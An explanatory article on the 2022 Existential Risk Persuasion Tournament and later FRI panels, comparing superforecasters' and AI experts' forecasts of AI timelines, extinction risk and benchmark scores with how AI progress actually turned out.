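# The superforecasters' late AI timelines in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and whether later progress discredits them

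## The 2022 tournament and what its superforecasters predicted about AI

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants estimated how likely threats such as artificial intelligence, nuclear war and pandemics were to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered narrower questions, including several on when AI would reach particular levels of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people forecast and how they could improve, ran the tournament online from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023.

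About half of the tournament's participants were superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. The rest were experts on one or another of the threats. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046, and the superforecasters put the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at roughly an eighth of the experts' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress over the next three years, and critics take this as a reason to discard the superforecasters' long-range numbers too. Whether that follows depends partly on the exact questions the forecasters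 answered in 2022, which were less clear-cut than the two dates suggest.

### Participants, stages and prizes

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (some of FRI's forum posts swap the two numbers). In its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock's team asked for at least three hours a week and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied as experts, and FRI's analysts sorted them by publications and work history.

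The result was a convenience sample, as Ezra Karger, an economist and the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the report that a reader quoted in a comment on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Worry about AI catastrophe is common among effective altruists. Selection may also have affected the superforecaster group. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to join because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

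The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update once more. At every stage, participants also wrote down their reasons. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and FRI paid the winners cash, which is why the tournament's name includes "persuasion".

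Every participant had to answer the main risk questions, but each received only a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions and could skip the rest. So the AI extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters, but the forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive come from only about 33 superforecasters and nine AI experts.

### Rewarding a forecast about 2100

For questions that resolve soon, FRI used an established method of payment. It set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. This helps little with questions about 2100, since few people will work harder today for ten dollars that arrive in 78 years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists this slow feedback among the reasons ordinary tournaments are poorly suited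 to existential risk.

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when the actual outcome is unavailable. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with good track records, splitting them into groups that cannot communicate with each other, and paying each forecaster according to how close her answer is to the other group's median. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero, or all write 100 million after a quick search. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches the question carefully, and believe that anyone who does so will arrive at the same figure, say 500 million, they can match her only by doing the research too.

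In a simple model of this scheme, each forecaster receives a noisy signal of the true value θ and submits a forecast f. She loses α(f − θ)² because she cares about the truth, and π(f − f̄)² for missing the others' average f̄, where π grows with the prize. Her best f is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. The model assumes that everyone's signal is centered on the truth, so her own signal is her best guess at both, and she reports it. This assumption matters because if all the signals err in the same direction, since everybody has absorbed the same outdated picture of a field, the forecasters will still agree and the scheme will still pay them. Karger and colleagues rely on strong track records to guard against bias, which works to the extent that forecasters' past accuracy carries over to the new subject.

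They also ran an experiment in early June 2021, in which 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy against the outcome, a second for closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third by lottery. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. A second measure, which used each person's whole probability distribution, put reciprocal scoring slightly behind ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). Reciprocal scoring therefore seems to elicit about as much care as ordinary scoring over a horizon of less than four weeks, but nobody has been able to test it on forecasts for 2060.

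For each long-run risk question in the XPT, participants gave their own belief and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions about others earned money, but the headline figures are the participants' own beliefs. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post written with FRI, describes the forecasts as "incentivized", which is true only indirectly.

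Superforecasters were better than experts at guessing other participants' forecasts, and within both groups the best guessers gave lower risks. This may be weak evidence that the lower figures are right. Hadshar notes in a companion post on AI risk that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters are a small circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know one another's views.

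### Two questions about dates

The advanced AI question asked for the year in which a single publicly known AI system would meet all four of these criteria:

1. It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine.
2. It answers questions across diverse fields of expertise with high competency.
3. It does equally well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming tasks.
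4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of real-time play.

The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. These intervals come from the forecasters' own 5th and 95th percentiles, so the typical superforecaster gave about a 5% chance to a date before 2035.

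That was late even by the standards of the time. On the day the XPT closed, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2028 for a weaker set of criteria for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 2040 for a stronger one. Hadshar places the XPT's criteria between the two, so they should have been easier to meet than the stronger set, yet the superforecasters' date was about twenty years later. At least one team knew this and thought the Metaculus crowd underestimated how hard it is to combine several abilities in one system. Another team thought that probably no developer would aim for exactly this combination, and that proving a powerful system can win at *Montezuma's Revenge* "might not be top priority."

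For the Bostrom question, forecasters estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists, which left the definition of AGI to a single expert.

| Probability that Bostrom affirms AGI | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 answers) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts (5 answers) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

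The second row is very weak evidence because it has only five respondents, though all 12 to 15 experts together gave a similar 45.5% for 2050. The 1% for 2030 is the boldest forecast in the table, since it leaves so little room for unexpectedly fast progress.

### How far the answers depend on the wording

After the tournament, FRI surveyed participants between November 2022 and February 2023, without prizes or team discussion, and 78 superforecasters answered the questions on AI timelines. The survey defined AGI as a scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labor, or transform the world about as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and gave a 3.8% chance to "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%. The 23 AI experts gave 20% for AGI and 15% for transformative AI.

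These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' Bostrom forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives roughly 42% for 2070, three times what they said when FRI asked about AGI directly. The different definitions surely explain part of the gap. Bostrom could declare that AGI exists on the day a laboratory demonstrates it, whereas a machine that replaces labor cheaply also has to be produced, approved by regulators and adopted by employers, and growth of 15% a year is even harder to reach. Someone could consistently expect very capable AI by 2060 and modest economic effects for decades after. News is a poor explanation, because ChatGPT came out during the survey period and should, if anything, have led to earlier dates.

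Definitions do not explain everything, though. About 26% of superforecasters in the survey gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI will arise within the next 50 years (by the end of 2072). The same 78 people gave a median of 3% for growth above 15% by 2100, lower than their median of 3.8% for the same event by 2070. The median for 2100 could not have been lower if each of them had been consistent.

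The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found a further gap when it put the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when training a transformative system becomes affordable. FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports a resulting probability of about 35% by 2070. Much of that result comes from Cotra's own assumptions about how much computation such a system needs, which FRI left in the model. Still, the superforecasters' forecasts of the inputs were compatible with much earlier dates than their overall AI timelines.

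The often-quoted 2060 is the earliest of several superforecaster timelines. It is a forecast for a set of four tests, so evidence about those tests bears on it directly. The same evidence bears less directly on the 13% forecast, and even less directly on the 3.8% forecast.

### The probabilities of disaster

The XPT asked about two levels of harm. A catastrophe meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI ends the human species or reduces the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

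| | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of about six on catastrophe and eight on extinction. Their forecasts for 2030 differ by factors of 35 and 200, although both groups thought disaster that soon was very unlikely.

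Later timelines explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk. When the survey asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% (for those who answered the survey) to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. On these figures, a superforecaster who accepted the shorter timeline would still have been several times less worried than the experts. The teams' written arguments give an idea of why. Several stressed how hard it would be logistically to kill all but 5,000 people, when two million live in the Sahara and some tribes have no contact with the outside world. Others replied that a superhuman system might invent methods nobody has thought of, or destroy the conditions for human life as a side effect of something else.

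It is unclear how literally to take such small percentages. FRI asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. After FRI showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had not yet tried this on the superforecasters or the experts.

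### What the teams argued, and who moved

One of the team summaries that Hadshar collects describes the main disagreement about timelines fairly well. Members with short timelines extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two. The others considered some 75 years of AI research, including many optimistic predictions that had failed.

The case for earlier dates began with scaling, the idea that existing methods will reach general intelligence with more data and computing power, without new theory. Teams noted that machine learning had been reaching milestones earlier than expected, and that DeepMind's Gato, a single model, could already do many different tasks. Some also argued for deferring to people such as Cotra who had studied the question for years and expected AGI sooner.

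Forecasters who expected slower progress replied that growth that looks exponential may be the first half of an S-curve, and that nobody can tell in advance when it will slow. They also argued that most human behavior has never been digitized, so most problems have no training data. One team cited an estimate that spending on the largest training runs could keep growing at its current pace only until 2023 or 2024, when it would exceed the total budgets of the biggest companies. Others noted that war, regulation or some catastrophe might interrupt progress, and that people who predict AI have a poor record, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil as the favorite example. This last argument is weaker than it seems because, as the other side kept pointing out, AI had advanced faster than forecasters expected in the years just before 2022. One team conceded that most of its members "might drastically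 underestimate the near-future advances of AI."

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other over the four months. The closest thing to an exception was the forecast for AI extinction by 2100, where the superforecasters went from 0.5% in the first stage to 0.38% at the end and the AI experts from 6% to 3%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion might explain the experts' drop, but so might news at the time that more people were working on AI safety. He put little weight on the statistical significance of the shift. Dropout makes any such change harder to measure, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19%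 of the superforecasters. Karger acknowledged that views might have moved more if everyone had stayed.

Discussion of when advanced AI would arrive seems to have mostly affected how much forecasters disagreed within their own group. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates shrank by 38%, while the AI experts' grew by 35%.

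## How the forecasts that have come due were scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and that September FRI published its scoring of them. The total is apparently so large because most questions asked about several dates, and each date counts separately. The 38 cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. On AI, both groups expected much less progress than happened, and the superforecasters expected the least. The headline of Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), which continues "They were all wrong," is therefore fair about AI, but the results on the other subjects are more mixed.

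### Four AI outcomes

Three of the AI questions asked for the best score any system would reach on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, and the system has to produce its own answers instead of choosing from a list. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. QuALITY tests reading with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

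The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

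As with the dates, participants gave percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, rather than the probability of a particular result. An analyst can draw a curve through these percentiles and use it to estimate how much probability the forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the real one. The 9.3% figure for MATH therefore seems to mean that the superforecasters as a group gave a 9.3% chance to a score at least as high as the one AI reached. One such surprise is weak evidence against them, since things with a 9% chance do happen. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence, although the same improvements in language models lie behind all of them.

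The percentages also depend on the deadline. The last of the 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025, but the benchmark questions asked for forecasts for 2024 and 2030, as Steinhardt (2023) notes in *AI forecasting two years in*. The exact day matters because MATH scores were climbing quickly. Barnett (2021) had asked on Metaculus, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, for the best result before 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. According to Steinhardt's reading of the tournament data, the AI experts' 95th percentile for 2024 was a score of 95%. The typical expert would therefore have given a score of 94.8% or higher little more than a 5% chance, well below the 21.4% in the table. Perhaps the tournament question resolved on a lower score, because of an earlier deadline or different rules. Or perhaps FRI averaged individual forecasters' probabilities and a few high ones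 pulled the figure up, in which case the typical expert was more surprised than the table suggests.

The experts' median forecast for when an AI would reach gold at the Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A Google system reached gold in July 2025, less than three years into the wait of about thirteen years that the superforecasters had expected.

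The Olympiad forecast is the most striking of the four misses, but it should count for slightly less because a question about when something will happen can resolve early only if the thing happens early. Had every AI failed at the 2025 Olympiad, the question would still be open, and nobody would have scored the forecasters who expected gold sooner. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem because they were going to come due regardless of the results.

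### Warnings in 2022 and 2023

The superforecasters could have known that forecasts of this kind tended to be too low. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created MATH, had commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. On the day of the first deadline, Google published results for its Minerva model, which solved 50.3%. On MMLU, another of the four benchmarks, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals.

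The 2022 MATH forecast would have looked far better if its deadline had been one day earlier. The forecast for 2025 would still have been too low, because AI had made nearly four years of expected progress in less than one. Not everything moved faster than expected. Video recognition was only slightly better than forecast (75.3% against 73.0%), and image classifiers withstood deliberately misleading images less well than forecast (66.6% against 70.4%).

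The average Hypermind participant stood to earn only about $20 per question, so low effort might explain some of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, around $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

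Some of the XPT's participants knew all this, and one cited the gap between 12.7% and 50.3% as "a warning to not underestimate future progress!" Even so, in the first stage the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the record that Minerva had just set. The AI experts forecast much higher scores, possibly because they had heard of Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stages, but not by enough, judging by the 9.3% in the table.

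The 2024 results were still unknown, so Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecasts of August 2023 as a stand-in, because those forecasters had an extra year of data. The Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. It gave chances of 15% and 30% that the scores would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentiles. If the 95th percentiles had been set correctly, all four figures would have been near 5%. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters last. Two years later, FRI also scored the AI experts above the superforecasters on these benchmarks.

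*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still cites Steinhardt's contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. By 2023, Steinhardt himself had a better opinion of the experts. He had thought they were worse than the forecasters, but he had based that on hallway conversations, and experts did fairly well when they wrote down formal predictions for a little money.

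A comment under his post suggests another reason why outsiders found MMLU so hard to forecast. Someone who took part in both contests skipped the MMLU question because they knew the result of GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, many months before the public did. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. So when the superforecasters were estimating how well AI might do by 2024, a system far above the published record already existed, and almost none of them could have known about it.

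### The cost of the largest training run

In *The Extinction Tournament*, the best-known early criticism, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) singled out the superforecasters' forecast of the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Their median was $35 million, but a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Alexander also doubted the superforecasters' date of 2060 and the experts' date in the mid-2040s, because GPT-4 already seemed close to passing the Turing test. He seems to have meant the advanced AI question, which has three criteria besides the Turing test, so this objection was weaker than the one about cost.

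Alexander did not conclude that the tournament's results were worthless. He argued that most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. Metaculus's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022, and he calculated that the same proportional increase would bring the superforecasters' estimate to only about 5%. When FRI called back a few participants in May 2023, they mostly kept their forecasts. Alexander also quoted the organizers' remark that the two groups' forecasts of benchmark scores for 2030 had barely differed. The organizers took this to mean that much of the dispute was about whether high scores show general intelligence or only optimization for narrow tasks.

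The spending forecast has more wrong with it than the 2024 figure. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares it with estimates by Epoch, a research group that tracks the computing power and money going into AI, and calls it "already inaccurate" in 2023. These are the figures from that post and a companion one by Hadshar:

| | Superforecasters | Experts of all kinds | Epoch |
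|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |

The experts' forecast of $60 million for 2024 equals Epoch's estimate for 2023, so any growth in 2024 would make it too low as well. OpenAI published neither the leaked figure nor Epoch's, but the dollar amounts would have to be off by almost half for the superforecasters' median to be right.

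The growth rates are further apart. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending on the largest run doubles every 8.4 years, rising from $35 million in 2024 to roughly $300 million in 2050. Starting from Epoch's $60 million and growing at Epoch's rates, spending would pass $300 million between 2025 and 2029. Some difference is to be expected, because Epoch extrapolated recent trends, while the tournament's rates run from 2024 to 2050, when most people would expect growth to slow somewhat.

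Many forecasters predicted low training costs because they started with the cost of recent projects and multiplied it by a modest amount. One team observed that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years. Others thought that a shortage of text would keep models small, that cheaper computing would offset the demand for bigger ones, or that technology companies were about to cut spending. On a related question about the price of computing power, some forecasters used old data and predicted, without realizing it, that future prices would be higher than current ones.

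These assumptions can move a timeline by decades. Epoch's Direct Approach model estimates when developers will be able to train transformative AI. With Epoch's own inputs, its median year is 2036. When FRI used the superforecasters' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress instead, the median moved to 2065, and with the experts' forecasts, to 2052. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

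In 2023 there was still a reason to withhold judgment, because a forecast of the largest sum anyone will spend by some date can be proved wrong before that date only if it is too low. Early checks of such forecasts therefore reveal the cautious forecasters' errors first. Cotra had predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025, and although this was far above Epoch's estimate for 2023, her forecast could still come true.

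### Accuracy over all the subjects

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

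Individual forecasters did not, however, beat two very simple rules. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. On such questions it is hard to improve on expecting more of the same. They also make the overall tie between superforecasters and experts a poor guide to AI, where the experts were clearly ahead and where a great deal changed in three years. (Accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risk.)

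Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. A median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It helps much less when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, and the superforecasters' median for the Olympiad gold was still ten years late.

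Both groups overestimated progress on the climate questions, which counts against attributing the AI misses to a general pessimism about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

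The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Two climate questions are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with the superforecasters discounting specialists' hopes for their own technology by a similar amount in every field. Their accuracy would then depend on whether the technology progressed as fast as the specialists hoped. One difference between the fields may be that cheap hydrogen and carbon capture require many physical plants, while a single new model can raise a benchmark record by tens of points the day it is published, as Minerva did.

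## What superforecasters have predicted since, and how AI progress compared

In June 2025, FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey in which the same people answer five or six new questions about AI roughly every month. Its samples are much larger than those behind the XPT's AI dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first three waves included 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

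LEAP has no teams or debates. FRI pays superforecasters about $83 per survey and experts about $167, and gives prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, twice as long as the median expert. Effective altruists were again overrepresented. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of those FRI had invited. When FRI gave them less weight to correct for this, the results barely changed.

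### AGI by 2047, but on a different question

For the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 human performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and gave the year they would expect this to happen if it does.

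The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median probability of 80% for both groups, and median years of 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts. (A footnote in the same announcement defines AGI differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and has no limit on cost.)

The difference between the XPT's 2060 and LEAP's 2047 doesn't measure how far superforecasters have moved their date, because the two surveys used different questions and different panels. The XPT's four tests are much narrower than LEAP's standard of nearly all office work at a tolerable price, so someone whose views had not changed since 2022 should have given LEAP a later date. But LEAP's median is earlier than it would otherwise be because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The superforecasters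 give that a probability of about 80%, so their probability of AGI by 2047 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so they would reach 62.5% in about 2057. FRI's announcement gives only the median year for the superforecasters, but their unconditional date would also be some years later than 2047. LEAP's superforecasters are also a new sample, recruited through Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters and sells their forecasts.

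The survey that followed the XPT is a somewhat better comparison with LEAP because it also asked about replacing human labor. Its median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, far below LEAP's 40% by 2047. But LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and the superforecasters' earlier answers had differed by a factor of three depending on how FRI described AGI.

The clearest evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds comes from a question that FRI asked the same people twice, nine months apart. It used the writer Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological impact, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists gave probabilities for the level that AI will reach by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the difference between the groups.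 Individual answers were noisy, though, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by as much.

Superforecasters are also no longer the more cautious group on every question. They expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they gave a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. But they expected self-driving cars to provide only 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts expected 20%.

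### A vote share reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, FRI described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, which were slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. For the rapid scenario, the average answers were 14% among superforecasters, 23% among experts and 26% among the public. The first version of the paper presented the experts' figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and FRI had to correct it.

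Critics on an online forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 20% if she expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. FRI accepted this and changed the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. The 2047 date does not have this problem because FRI asked for a probability and a year.

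The critics also thought the scenarios might bias the answers. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose one of the three scenarios. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, but agreed that FRI should include those words whenever it reports the result.

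### Most of the newer forecasts were also too low

LEAP's forecasters knew about ChatGPT and the models that followed it, so they had less excuse than the XPT's participants for expecting slow progress. These are some of their median forecasts:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% (experts) | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026, on a revised test |
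| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (experts) | at least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% (experts) | at least 33% |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Several of these outcomes come from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts did better but were still too slow, and that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

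FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems that often take specialists hours or days. Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for it, so the experts' figures in the table roughly represent both groups. The forecasts for 2025 were not far off, since the typical expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3% and the actual score was 40.7%. The 2026 scores were more surprising. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 87% for an Anthropic model, and Todd gives 94% by September. The typical expert had given a 25% chance to a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

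The test itself had changed in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 of the problems covered by the forecast and removed five others in June 2026. If some of the old answers were wrong, a model that solved those problems correctly would have lost points, so part of the later rise may come from the corrections. It is still hard to read a score above 90% as anything other than progress arriving years early. (Todd's own miss may be smaller than he says. He dates his forecast of 32% to the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030.)

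The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The median expert had forecast that score for 2030. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, by the end of 2025. The percentages may exaggerate the jump because, according to a reader's comment, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them.

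METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This was slightly below the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year, so their forecast had not yet proved too low, but nearly eight months of the year remained. They expected a horizon of eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

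Checking the 2030 forecasts this early has the same bias as scoring the XPT's Olympiad question did. By Todd's figures, the companies passed the revenue forecast months before its deadline, so the bias does not apply to that forecast in the same way.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters of every kind. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems chosen in 2000. Superforecasters gave similar answers, and Todd gave 7%. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. Some panelists gave low forecasts partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so their forecasts didn't only reflect what they thought AI would be able to do.

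### What forecasters got right

Todd finds that he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. They were also fairly close in expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025; the actual figure was 5.7%. The large misses in the table are on tests of AI ability and on the revenue of two companies.

A different group had forecast 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. LEAP's experts, who made their forecast several months later, predicted 31% for the same date. The survey group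 was also close on machine-learning research tasks, but overestimated one programming benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated a cybersecurity one (62% forecast, 82% actual).

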